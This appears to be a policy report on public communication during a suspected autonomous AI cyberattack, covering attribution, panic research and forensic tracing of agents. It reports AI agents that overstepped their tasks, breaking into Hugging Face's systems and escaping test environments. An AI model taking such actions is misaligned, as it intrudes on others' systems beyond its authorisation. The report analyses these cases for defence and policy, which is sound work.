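# What governments should tell the public when an attack might come from an autonomous AI

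## When an attack might come from an AI acting alone

An autonomous AI attack is a harmful action by an AI system that no person chose or directed at the time. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, acknowledged one. Its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and data, and Hugging Face had already reported the breach to law enforcement without knowing whose AI was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Few people outside the technology industry felt any effect. Governments also have to plan for more serious cases, in which a hospital network or water utility fails, people ask whether an AI did it, and officials have to respond before anyone knows.

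An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions by itself to carry out a task. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent can book travel or read and answer email. Agents often do this unsupervised, with access to the internet and their users' personal information (Tuquero, 2026, *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*). The developer, the company that built the AI model inside the agent, often holds the records that show what the agent did.

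Attribution is the finding of who or what caused an attack, and how sure the investigators are. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, separates the machine that carried out an intrusion, the perpetrator who launched it, and the party ultimately responsible. In Lin's example, an attack on a US military computer comes from a PC in Arkansas whose 84-year-old owner knows nothing about it. A man in Greece controls the PC. He belongs to a Russian crime group whose head is a friend of a Russian intelligence officer. Blocking the PC, arresting the man and protesting to Moscow would each require a different finding, with its own degree of doubt.

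An AI agent disrupts the middle part of this scheme because there may be no person at the keyboard. It also blurs Lin's first step, deciding whether a computer misbehaved through malice or by accident. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but for Hugging Face the event was still an intrusion into its network.

### Four explanations

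When systems fail and investigators find traces of AI, a government may have four explanations in front of it at once.

People may be using AI as a tool. In November 2026 Google's threat analysts described what they called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, but hackers ran it, according to the headline of Otto (2026), *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. "Automated" describes how the work was done, not who wanted it done. When people pick the targets and AI does much of the work, the event is a human-directed AI attack. This looks like the common case, since the US cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to "numerous" incidents involving such tools, as Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*.

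An agent may have gone beyond its assigned task. Tuquero describes a small example from August 2026, when a man asked his AI assistant to book a gym class. It booked him in for weeks beyond the permitted period and pushed another customer off the waiting list. The Hugging Face intrusion was a much larger case of the same kind, in which agents had a test to solve and concluded that Hugging Face would have the solution.

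An AI agent may have nobody in charge of it, though there is no confirmed case. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) counts AI systems breaking into computers and breaking out of their test environments as things that have happened, and full escape as still hypothetical. Examples therefore have to be fictional, such as a RAND exercise in which uncontrolled agents with no known motives spread through the world's networks. An agent with no owner can also look the same from outside as one whose owner has not yet noticed it. In September 2026, volunteers were finding AI agents on abandoned websites, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) could describe one group of thousands only as "believed to be" OpenAI's.

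What looks like an attack may also be a fault. In 2024 a coding error at the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports, health services and news networks, according to an article in The Sociable about robot insurgencies.

The term "autonomous AI attack" covers both an agent that overstepped its task and one with nobody in charge. Journalists and experts often say that an AI "went rogue", but they mean different things by it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Tuquero that an agent may go rogue when it takes actions that its instructions did not spell out. An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) thought the phrase risky because, in one set of incidents at the AI company Anthropic, the agents had done what people told them to do. If a minister says that an AI "went rogue", the public still won't know whether anyone can switch it off.

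### Why the cause matters, and when it can wait

The cause first determines who can stop the harm. If criminals are steering the agent, the victim's defenders and the police have to stop it. If the agent overstepped a task, its user or developer may be able to shut it down once they realise that it is theirs. OpenAI took longer to recognise its agents than Hugging Face took to detect the attack. If nobody is in charge of the agent, network operators in many countries would have to act together. If the cause is a fault, the supplier has to repair it.

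*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which four groups, 50 people in all, played the US president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack of unknown origin had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players saw an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to move forces to forestall China elsewhere, but if a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They could not do both. About a third of the players were current or former officials and the rest were analysts, so the exercise is better evidence of this dilemma than of what a real cabinet would do.

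Responsibility also depends on the cause, but CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) reports that existing US law may not make clear who is liable when an AI agent breaks into a system. The public still forms a view about who is to blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants a fictional story about the hacking of bank accounts and asked them to rate how much the user and the AI were to blame, from 0 to 100. When the user told the AI to hack the accounts, the user scored 87 and the AI 47. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose hacking as the means, the AI scored 74 and the user 50. The scores were almost the same when the AI also chose the goal, with 73 for the AI and 49 for the user.

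Participants distinguished sharply between an AI that followed an order and one that picked its own methods, but barely between one that overstepped a task and one that set its own goals. Responders need the second distinction, because an AI that was given a task usually has someone who can call it off. An official who says only that "an AI acted on its own" may leave the public imagining the more alarming case, an AI that set its own goals.

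People blame developers as well. Participants in the same research rated the developer as a strong cause of the harm when the story mentioned one. When YouGov asked Britons about AI systems that had got into other organisations' computers during tests, 56% held the company that built and deployed the AI most responsible, while 8% chose government or regulators and 7% chose the company whose systems the AI had entered. That poll treated the cause as established. A government that names an AI as the attacker on thin evidence therefore also directs blame toward a company and away from itself.

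In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups of American conservatives and liberals. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from the heads of AI companies did not persuade conservatives that AI could cause a catastrophe, but that the story of the Hugging Face intrusion made the danger plausible. Many participants were horrified, and some brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The script had mentioned Hollywood and science fiction, which probably helped prompt those references, and the study aimed to find arguments for regulation. Still, the result suggests that a real case of an AI acting alone frightens people in a way that expert forecasts do not.

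What people should do in the first hours usually depends on what has broken, not on who or what broke it. If the water plant has failed, households need to know whether the water is safe. The RAND players looked for "no-regret" measures, steps the government could take whatever the origin of the attack, and named stronger defences for critical infrastructure and the isolation of data centres that might be compromised. The FBI's December 2026 advice to organisations also makes sense whether or not a criminal is steering the agent. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the bureau wants automatic containment of intrusions and human approval for payments.

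Sometimes the right advice depends on the cause. If an agent is still spreading through a particular make of router, owners should unplug the router. If a bad update has disabled it, they may do better to leave it alone until the repair arrives. Even then, officials need to know only the mechanism, which they can often learn well before they learn who was behind it.

### What a statement contains, and who makes it

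Suppose that eleven hospitals lose access to their patient records at six in the morning. Officials can do four things in a public statement:

- advise action: which hospitals still take emergencies, and that patients should bring a list of their medicines;
- describe the event: eleven hospitals, records offline since six, no reports of trouble elsewhere;
- explain the cause, with its uncertainty: investigators have found traces of an AI agent, do not know whether a person directed it, and have not ruled out a faulty update;
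- say when more will follow: at two in the afternoon, even if there is nothing new.

Hospital managers can confirm what has happened and what people should do within an hour or so. Finding the cause may take weeks, and the first account of it may be wrong. If officials lead with "AI attack on hospitals", they tie sound advice to the part of the statement most likely to change. Governments also don't consistently say how unsure they are about causes. The Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung found that only some official attributions of cyber operations mention evidence or likelihood, and that states gave a level of confidence in a few cases.

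Several parties will compete to give that account, and none of them is neutral. Security agencies have much of the technical evidence, but they also have reasons to withhold some of it, such as an open investigation or a weakness that other attackers could use. CISA's advisory on AI attack tools described the incidents and the kinds of organisation they had hit, but a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected.

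Political leaders are responsible for the whole response to an attack, and its cause may embarrass them. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, put senior German, Dutch and French officials through a simulated crisis in which criminals exploited an AI model from a state-funded developer. To act against the developer, the players had to admit a failure of their own. The players also judged specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence. No members of the public took part, so this finding reflects only the officials' judgment.

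Victims want help and want to know what happened to them. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that after the July intrusion Delangue asked OpenAI to release the details and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. A victim may also prefer the attacker to be unprecedented, because people are less likely to blame a company for failing to stop something new.

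Developers know the most and have the most to lose in court, which gives them a motive to say little. They also have a motive to publicize an attack, because admitting that their models can break into another company advertises the models. Platformer points out that OpenAI published far more about the Hugging Face intrusion than US rules required, but the security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, for *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that the announcement was publicity first and apology second. Governments cannot easily check a developer's account in either case, and the players in the European exercises had to rely on whatever the developer chose to share.

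### Where the evidence comes from

Direct evidence about autonomous AI attacks comes from a few incidents in 2026. In August the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, reviewed three of them in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) and stressed that nobody had specifically authorised what the models did to real systems. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, all the incidents reported by then had occurred while people were testing the models' hacking abilities. The gym booking shows that agents also overstep in ordinary use, though the harm in that case was trivial. These cases show how long investigators needed and what companies disclosed, but very little about how a frightened public reacts, because most people in the Engagious groups had not heard of the Hugging Face intrusion until the researchers told them.

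The rest of the evidence comes from other emergencies. Disaster sociologists have studied what people do when they receive a warning, epidemic researchers have studied how officials communicate while the facts change, and research on terrorism covers deliberate harm and the rush to name a culprit. The evidence on behaviour should carry over best, because a family without power faces much the same choices whatever caused the outage. The evidence on blame carries over less well, because a company built the suspected AI and keeps its records, whereas a flood has no culprit and the suspects in a terrorist attack are people with motives the public can understand.

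No published study appears to have shown people different official statements about a possible autonomous AI attack and measured what they believed, feared or did. Such an experiment would close part of this gap. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people and found extinction the weakest theme and harm to jobs and children the strongest, but its purpose was to mobilise citizens for a cause. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) varied whether a hypothetical assistant was autonomous and measured how threatened people felt, but the scenario included no attack or official explanation. Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, is closer to the question of who should speak. That study varied whether 635 Chinese adults received information from governments, scientists, AI companies or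 other sources, but the information was about AI risk, not an emergency under way.

Carro and Lagnado's study of blame comes closest to this situation, but its participants were told exactly what the user and the AI had each done, to leave as little doubt as possible about the facts. In the first hours after an attack, a government has to address people who have good reason to doubt the facts.

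## Why officials expect panic, and what people do in emergencies

Officials sometimes say little in the first hours of an emergency because they think people will panic. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the plant's operator hid the seriousness of the situation from the public and even from government officials. According to the sociologist Clarke's *Panic* (2002), its representatives were trying to "ease the level of panic and concern". An official who suspects that an AI agent has shut down a payment system may also be tempted to say little. Whether that makes sense depends on how frightened people behave, which sociologists have studied since the late 1940s.

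### What counts as panic

In everyday speech, "panic" can mean being very frightened, driving out of town, buying too much bottled water or passing on a wild story. Disaster researchers use the word more narrowly, for fleeing or grabbing things in ways that ignore other people and make matters worse. Fear alone does not qualify, nor does leaving a burning building in a hurry.

Researchers have never fully agreed on how to define panic. In *The Sociology of Panic* (2001), E. L. Quarantelli, co-founder of the Disaster Research Center in the United States, describes an older usage that equates panic with extreme and groundless fear, after the Greek god Pan, who could supposedly cause terror where no threat existed. Other writers reserve the word for flight in which people drop even the strongest social rules, as when parents abandon young children to save themselves. In 1954 Quarantelli had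 combined the two, defining panic as acute fear with a loss of self-control, followed by flight that was neither social nor rational. Another sociologist, Norris Johnson, left out flight and defined panic as "selfish competition uncontrolled by social and cultural constraints". *Panic and Human Behavior in Fire & Emergency Situations*, from CTIF, the international association of fire services, lists this among several definitions.

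Many of these writers agree that people panic only when they see a way out. Quarantelli notes that miners trapped behind a collapsed tunnel do not panic, because they see no escape. Panic is more likely when an exit seems to be closing.

Officials who use the word "panic" loosely can misread what the public needs. After someone sent anthrax through the US mail in 2001, many people sought information. In *Metaphors Matter*, Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski (2006) criticize commentators and even emergency professionals for confusing such ordinary reactions with panic. If someone rings a hospital to ask whether it is open, an official who treats the call as panic is likely to give less information to a person who is asking for more.

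### Why researchers think panic is rare

American governments paid for the first disaster studies because they feared the public would panic after a nuclear attack. By the 1960s, according to Tierney and colleagues, the researchers had reached the opposite conclusion. Residents did much of the search and rescue themselves, communities suspended old quarrels, and crime usually fell. Quarantelli told Clarke he would be "hard pressed" to find more than a very few marginal cases of panic in the Center's nearly 700 field studies. He no longer thought the word belonged in social science.

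Some famous panics were also smaller than reported. In 1938 an American radio drama presented a Martian invasion as news, and a well-known book later blamed the resulting panic on listeners' lack of critical ability. Quarantelli points out that only 12% of the audience gave the story any credence, and that the book's accounts of people fleeing came from newspapers, not from its own survey. In the 1970s a Swedish station broadcast a fictional accident at the Barsebäck nuclear plant. Within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic, but a systematic survey found that fewer than 10% of the audience had believed the programme, fewer than 1% had done anything about it, and nobody had fled. These cases are good evidence that journalists can invent a panic, but weaker evidence of how people behave when they believe a warning, because so few listeners believed these broadcasts.

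In 1977, a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people. Around 1,200 people were in the worst-hit room, and when staff told them to leave, most lined up calmly at two side exits. Some screamed and pushed once smoke and flames came in. Johnson, who studied the fire, found mostly cooperation, and Clarke concludes that more people would have lived if they had felt the urgency sooner. *Understanding mass panic and other collective responses to threat and disaster* (2005), a literature review, describes the same problem. People under threat tend to look for familiar people and places, and a group may leave so late that its members put their lives at risk. The most recent review, *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters* (Aguirre, 2025), also treats evacuation as social behaviour. An official who softens a warning to prevent panic may therefore add to a delay that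 is already dangerous.

There are two reasons for caution about the claim that panic is rare. Clarke concedes that nobody has surveyed all disasters, so the claim rests on case studies and not on a measured rate. It also depends partly on how panic is defined. If panic has to be both selfish and irrational, hardly anything will qualify, since most behaviour makes sense to the person doing it. The research supports the claim that people seldom abandon each other, but it does not establish that they seldom cause trouble for the emergency services.

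People do not always unite in emergencies, either. *The First 72 Hours*, a handbook on disaster response, notes that people can panic, that crime continues in high-crime areas, and that communities may become less united in long-running technological disasters that involve hazardous substances. Such disasters often have a company to blame and no clear end, and the same could be true of an attack by an AI agent.

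### Strangers in the London bombings

On 7 July 2005 bombers attacked three underground trains and a bus in London, killing 52 people. Researchers had found that people in earlier disasters helped their families, friends and colleagues, but most of these passengers were commuters who did not know each other.

Drury, Cocking and Reicher, in *The Nature of Collective Resilience*, analysed accounts of the 2005 London bombings from more than 90 survivors and 56 witnesses, looking for signs of selfishness and mass panic or of help and unity. Selfish behaviour was rare and mutual help was more common. Many survivors still thought they might die after the explosions, and at least some described a sense of unity that grew out of that danger. This sense of unity was linked to helping.

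*20 years since the London bombings* (Drury, 2025) describes how passengers shared water, lifted the injured, tied tourniquets and worked together to remove train doors. They were on their own for more than 15 minutes before professional rescuers reached them. Drury argues that the shared danger turned strangers into a group, so they could cooperate without already being friends.

The sample consisted of people who had given accounts of that day, and a passenger who trampled someone has little reason to come forward. The witnesses' accounts partly correct for this, since witnesses had no motive to hide a stranger's selfishness, but the study cannot show what share of the passengers behaved badly.

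It is also unclear how far the finding applies to a cyberattack. The passengers could see that they were in the same situation, but when a bank's systems fail, customers find out one at a time, at home or at a till, and may see the people ahead of them in the queue as competitors.

### Three Mile Island and the Hawaii alert

At Three Mile Island, unlike in London, people had to interpret official messages before acting, and the messages changed from day to day. The accident began early on Wednesday 28 March 1979. On Thursday the governor of Pennsylvania, Dick Thornburgh, said there was "no cause for alarm", even for pregnant women and little children. On Friday, after a morning of conflicting reports, he went on television and advised pregnant women and preschool children to leave the area within five miles of the plant.

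If only the people the governor advised to leave had gone, there would have been about 3,400 evacuees. As many as 200,000 people left, according to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. *Panic at Three Mile Island*, on the engineering history site ETHW, gives a figure of over 100,000. About 39% of the people living within 15 miles left, and half of the evacuees travelled 85 miles or more. Some families left before Friday. Meyer, a reporter for the Pennsylvania broadcaster WITF, describes people packing up on the day of the accident.

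ETHW calls these residents "panic-stricken". Disaster researchers call what they did an evacuation shadow, meaning that people whom officials consider safe leave as well. Tierney and colleagues say that such people may be cautious, or may not understand or trust the warning. The warning at Three Mile Island gave residents reason to be cautious and to misunderstand or distrust it. It covered a four-year-old but not a nine-year-old in the same family. A family six miles from the reactor was outside the warning area, but the wind could carry radiation there. The governor had also told the public the opposite a day earlier. Driving to a relative's house for the weekend was an easy precaution, and a reasonable one even though the release turned out to have negligible health effects.

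Sensational reporting is also often blamed. According to Power Magazine, the federal commission on the accident analysed a week of network, wire service and major newspaper coverage and found that 60% of the clearly alarming or reassuring passages were reassuring. Among statements on technical matters, the share was 73%. But these figures don't measure which passages people noticed, and the same article adds that frightened people pick up on the negative ones.

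The extra evacuation could still have done harm if the reactor had been about to release a large cloud of radiation, because more than 100,000 additional people on the roads could have delayed the families the governor most wanted to move.

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii received a false emergency alert: "Ballistic missile threat inbound to Hawaii. Seek immediate shelter. This is not a drill." An employee of the state's emergency agency had mistaken an exercise for a real attack. The agency posted on Twitter at 8:20 that there was no threat, but its correction did not reach phones until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. The agency had no false-alarm message ready to send.

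People called their families, some to say goodbye. They hid in bathrooms and garages, and students ran across the University of Hawaii campus looking for shelter. In one widely shared video, adults lowered children into a storm drain. These people had good reason to be terrified, and many of them responded by looking after someone else.

People in Hawaii also didn't know what to do when they received the false missile alert in 2018. It told them to seek shelter without saying what counted as shelter, in a state where few buildings have basements. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later sorted thousands of tweets from that morning and found that, before the correction, people were mostly trying to understand the alert, share it and check whether it was true. After the correction, many complained that they had not known how to respond and said they no longer trusted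 the authorities. Twitter users don't represent everyone in Hawaii, but their complaints are consistent with the alert's lack of detail about shelter.

The Hawaii alert also shows the risk of acting too quickly. A government that announces an AI attack within minutes, based on a single report, could cause the same terror when there is no attack. Waiting for confirmation ends when the report is confirmed or disproved, but waiting to avoid panic has no natural end.

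### How elite panic works

In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) shift the question of panic from the public to the people in charge. They propose that elites may fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves, and give examples, including some from their own research on the 2001 anthrax attacks. In this report, "elite panic" means officials' exaggerated fear of the public, which leads them to withhold information or impose excessive controls.

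Officials expect panic partly because of disaster films and partly because survivors often say "panic" when they mean fear. Clarke quotes a passenger from a 1999 plane crash in Arkansas who said that "panic set in" and then described letting a flight attendant and six to eight other people out before him. People rarely notice evidence to the contrary. According to Tierney and colleagues, when a town has no looting after a storm, news reports credit the National Guard troops sent to prevent it.

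Blaming panic can also be convenient. In 1979, 11 people died in a crush outside a rock concert in Cincinnati, and the public blamed a stampede. About 8,000 people had been waiting at a building not designed for such a crowd. In 2001, some 130 people died at a football ground in Ghana after police fired tear gas into the crowd while the exits were locked. Clarke argues that in each case the word "panic" shifts attention from the organisers or the police to the victims. After a cyberattack, an agency that had left a network unprotected would have a similar reason to focus on the public's behaviour.

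Because officials expect disorder, they hold back bad news or reassure people too much. People then compare what they hear with what they can see. Clarke gives the example of the US Army's programme to destroy its chemical weapons. The Army said none of the chemicals could escape, but mustard gas and sarin did, and each time the Army said nobody had been in danger. Researchers at the University of Arizona found that many people did not trust the Army's promises. This distrust will matter if there is ever a serious leak and the Army has to tell its neighbours to leave. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the mayor of New York, Bill de Blasio, urged residents to go about their lives, and later explained that he had wanted to avoid panic.

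People then turn to rumour for what officials have not told them. Openness would reduce rumour but not end it. Tierney and colleagues treat exchanging rumours as an extension of how people ordinarily find things out, and in Hawaii people were checking with each other within minutes, though nobody was hiding anything. It would also be unfair to blame concealment for everything at Three Mile Island. Governor Thornburgh may well have believed the reassurance he gave on Thursday, because the operator, fearing panic, had kept officials as well as the public from learning the facts he needed to advise people well.

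Over-control did serious harm after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. Tierney and colleagues read two weeks of coverage in three newspapers, which described gangs of looters, murders and the rape of children. The stories of murder and child rape in the Superdome, the stadium used as a shelter, proved groundless. Officials were among the sources of the alarm, including the police superintendent, who said that armed thugs had taken over the convention center. Within three days of the storm, the governor and the mayor ordered officers to go after lawbreakers instead of concentrating on rescue, while people were still stranded in flooded houses.

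That analysis was preliminary and relied on quotations that the researchers judged typical, not on a count. They also acknowledged that no one knew how much looting there had been. Large-scale looting does sometimes happen. After Hurricane Hugo in 1989, it broke out on the Caribbean island of St. Croix but not in other places the storm hit. Quarantelli, who investigated, pointed to the near-total destruction of the island's buildings, the collapse of its public services, high crime and class and racial resentment before the storm, and residents not knowing when help would come. Officials can reduce that uncertainty even when they can't change the other conditions.

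In an AI emergency, officials might over-control by ordering AI services switched off or internet connections cut across a region before anyone knows whether that would stop the attack. Hospitals and repair crews may depend on those services.

It is hard to say how often elite panic produces these results. The cases come from researchers who were looking for it, and most of the cases ended badly. If officials keep quiet about a danger and it passes, usually nobody finds out. Clarke and Chess call their argument "evocative, not definitive".

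### Bank runs and empty shelves

Some mass reactions harm everyone even though each person acts reasonably. Suppose 1,000 people have each deposited £1,000 in a bank, which keeps £100,000 in cash and has lent out the rest. On an ordinary day 20 people withdraw their money, and the bank pays them from its cash. If word spreads that everyone is about to withdraw, the first 100 get paid, and the bank has to call in or sell its loans, probably at a loss, to pay the others. A customer who expects the others to withdraw should therefore withdraw too, even if the loans are sound. The model of bank runs that the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published in 1983 has two stable outcomes, one in which people leave their money in the bank and one in which they all withdraw it, and news can move the bank from the first to the second.

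People can rush to withdraw their money without being hysterical or pushing in the queue. As at a crowded exit, they see a way out that is closing. Studies of fires and earthquakes did not measure this kind of behaviour, and Clarke stretches their findings when he includes Alan Greenspan among the officials who believed in the myth of panic. Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, worried about such a rush before the feared computer failures of the year 2000. It never came, but the worry was sensible, and the central bank dealt with it in part by preparing extra banknotes.

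The same logic explains why shops run out of goods. Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021) argues that the lockdowns of 2020 proved officials' anxieties wrong, because fear did not lead to looting or revolt in Wuhan, Milan or New York. It is right about violence, but toilet paper still disappeared from shelves in many countries, because households that expected to spend weeks at home bought more of it and others hurried to get some before it ran out.

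A cyberattack has already led people to stock up. In May 2021 criminals broke into the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries close to half of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline for five days. Officials asked people not to hoard, but drivers filled their tanks while they could, and thousands of filling stations ran dry. Bulk buying reportedly returned during the US outages of November 2026.

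So the finding that people rarely panic cannot by itself justify early disclosure when an attack hits payments or supplies. Accurate news started a run on the British bank Northern Rock in 2007. On the evening of 13 September, the BBC reported that the bank had asked the Bank of England for emergency support, and customers were queuing outside its branches the next morning. Officials correctly said that the bank was solvent, but the queues continued because deposit insurance then covered only the first £2,000 in full. They faded after the government guaranteed the deposits on 17 September, which removed the reason to withdraw money before other customers did.

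Early disclosure still makes sense if people can already see the damage. When cards stop working in every shop and officials say nothing, customers will guess at the cause and how long the outage will last. Officials can give them facts that help them decide whether to hoard, such as which banks have a problem, whether balances are safe, how much cash each person can withdraw, and when the next deliveries are due.

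An intrusion that the public hasn't noticed is a harder case. If investigators find an AI agent inside a payment system that still works, an immediate announcement could set off a rush for cash that does more harm than the agent has done. A delay of some hours is defensible if officials use it to arrange a guarantee, move banknotes or agree purchase limits with shops. It is much harder to defend if customers could protect themselves in the meantime, for instance by stopping a transfer. Delay also gives insiders time to move their own money first, and a journalist may break the story before officials are ready. Northern Rock's customers heard the news from the BBC on a Thursday evening, and the government had no guarantee to offer them until the following Monday.

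## What investigators can know about the cause, and when

When officials speak early, how much they say about the cause depends on what investigators have found. Investigators usually learn, in rough order, what was damaged, which tool did it, which account or machine the tool ran from, which person or company was behind that account, and what the intent was. Different people hold the evidence at each step, and the later steps usually take longer.

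### From the damage to the intent

The victim sees the damage first. If an attack blocks access to patient records, hospital staff know within minutes. Theft takes longer to notice because the original data stays in place. *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026) reports that when Hugging Face announced the July intrusion, it was still checking whether the agent had affected partner or customer data. Some damage may never be discovered. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) describes 48 hours of work on public data about OpenAI agents that had probed websites for months. Some of the agents' methods had left records erased or out of reach, so the team could not rule out that the agents had accessed sensitive data.

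The victim's security staff, or a firm they hire, then look for the tool in logs, leftover files and the commands the intruder ran. They can often recognise an AI agent within hours or days, because agents tend to leave a lot of traces. Otto reported that, according to Google analysts, such tools give up stealth for speed.

To trace the account or machine, investigators need records from internet providers, cloud companies and AI developers that connect an address or a login to a customer. They may get an answer within days if those companies cooperate, but it can take months if they need a court order in another country. The trail may also end at an innocent party, like the owner of the PC in Arkansas in Lin's example.

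Finding the person or company behind the account can take years, particularly if a government is responsible. According to Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, security companies can group attacks by their technical similarities and link them to known hackers, but usually only states go on to discuss legal responsibility. For example, Britain and the United States blamed Russia in February 2018 for NotPetya, a destructive program that had spread from Ukraine in June 2017, but American prosecutors did not set out their detailed technical evidence until October 2020.

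*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats the NotPetya evidence as a model for technical attribution. Several independent forensic clues pointed to the same state, and none would have been enough alone. Who gave the order is a separate question, and according to the paper, investigators cannot answer it for Chinese operations because no public record documents the chain of command.

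Intent is usually the last thing investigators learn, and with an AI agent they have to ask both what the user wanted and why the agent did what it did. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the AI agent OpenClaw, shows that investigators can often follow a session from the user's request, through the agent's reasoning, to the commands it ran. They can then sort each action into one of four groups:

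- the user directly ordered it;
- the agent inferred it from an ambiguous instruction;
- the agent started it on its own;
- the evidence does not show which.

An attack was human-directed if the user ordered the harm, and autonomous if the agent inferred it or started it. Investigators who have the session record may be able to tell which within days, but without it they may never know. Even a complete record can leave doubt, because a model may respond differently to the same input, so rerunning the session won't necessarily confirm their explanation.

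### What speed can and cannot show

Investigators tend to suspect an AI agent when an intruder works very fast, never stops, and tries something new within seconds of failing. A person has to read the result of one command before typing the next, and has to sleep. Older attack programs also work fast and without breaks, but they follow a script, so rapid changes of approach are the better sign that an AI model is choosing the steps.

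None of this shows whether a person is directing the attack. Someone can choose a target, start an agent and leave it running, and the victim's logs will look much like those left by an agent that has overstepped its task. The Russian-speaking hackers in Google's case used a system called exploit_agent that could succeed without further help. *BOSSAI*, a November 2026 report by the security company Acronis, describes one operator who ran 12 AI agents against organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. A victim who saw only the traffic could easily have thought that a large team was responsible, or that no person was involved.

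Better clues to a person's involvement include a ransom demand, a choice of targets that benefits somebody, or a server rented weeks before the attack. The information an agent looked for can also hint at its original task. Majid and colleagues found searches for health and trade statistics, which suggested that someone had given the agents research to do, possibly as a test. These clues can mislead, because a criminal could make an attack look like a research task, and an agent told to raise money could write a ransom note.

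### Why the developer's records often settle the question

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) explains why neither the victim nor the developer can trace an agent alone. The victim sees what the agent did but not the account behind it. The developer, or another company that hosts the model, sees each request to the model and the account that sent it, but not what the agent did to other people's systems. In the Hugging Face case, the two companies traced the agent only when their investigations connected.

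Once investigators have matched the two sets of records, they may learn the account, its owner and the agent's instructions all at once, so they can answer a question in a few hours that has been open for weeks.

Chocron and colleagues propose a faster way to match an agent to an account. While the agent is still active, the police or another authorised body plant a distinctive phrase, or "canary", in something the agent will read. This could be a made-up reference code. The hosting company then finds the account by searching its logs from a narrow period for that phrase. In the researchers' tests, the method worked almost perfectly when the operator wasn't trying to hide. A careful criminal could filter out odd codes before they reached the model, so the researchers also tested signals that can't be removed without making the agent worse at its job, such as the combination of topic and tone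 in a phone call.

The method works only if the agent is still reading, its model runs on a company's servers, and the company answers honestly. If attackers run a downloaded model on their own machines, no developer has logs of what it did. Companies that host models may keep their logs for only a limited time. Investigators should therefore ask the main developers on the first day to preserve their records, before anyone knows which company is relevant.

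### A worked example

Invented numbers can illustrate the difference between weak and strong evidence. Suppose that before examining an incident, officials think there is a 95% chance that people directed it, a 4% chance that an agent went beyond its task, and a 1% chance that nobody is in charge of the agent. Investigators then find that the intruder worked at machine speed. Assume that they would find this in 80% of human-directed attacks and in 90% of attacks of each of the other two kinds.

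Officials update the starting figures with Bayes' rule. They multiply each figure by the probability of the evidence under that explanation, then divide each product by the total so that the results add up to 100%. For human direction, the product is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The other two products are 0.036 and 0.009, so the total is 0.805. The updated probability of human direction is 0.76 / 0.805, or about 94%.

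Next, a developer finds that its records of a test run match the attack. Assume that this would happen in one in 1,000 human-directed attacks, through coincidence or error, in half of the cases in which an agent overstepped, and in 5% of the cases with nobody in charge. The same calculation, for 10,000 imaginary incidents, looks like this:

| | People directed it | Agent went beyond its task | Nobody in charge |
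|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 9,500 (95%) | 400 (4%) | 100 (1%) |
| Those with machine speed | 7,600 (94%) | 360 (4.5%) | 90 (1%) |
| Those that also match a test run | 7.6 (4%) | 180 (94%) | 4.5 (2%) |

Machine speed is nearly as common in attacks directed by people as in autonomous ones, so it barely changed the probability that the attack was autonomous. A minister who announced an autonomous AI attack on that evidence would be wrong about 94% of the time. A minister who blamed criminals would usually be right, but would have to retract the claim if the developer's records later pointed to a test. The hospital statement described earlier avoids both mistakes because it leaves open whether a person directed the agent.

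The starting figures matter a great deal until the strong evidence arrives. If officials had begun with 50%, 40% and 10%, the evidence of machine speed would have moved them only to about 47%, 42% and 11%, still far from colleagues who began at 95%. After the test-run match, both groups would think it at least 94% likely that an agent had overstepped.

The match is this strong as evidence only if it is precise. Suppose investigators accept a loose match, such as a test that was running on the same day, and would find one in 5% of human-directed attacks. Human direction would then still be the most likely explanation, at about 67%. Real investigators won't have numbers like these, but they can ask how often they would see the same evidence if their favoured explanation were wrong.

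### When the developer is also a suspect

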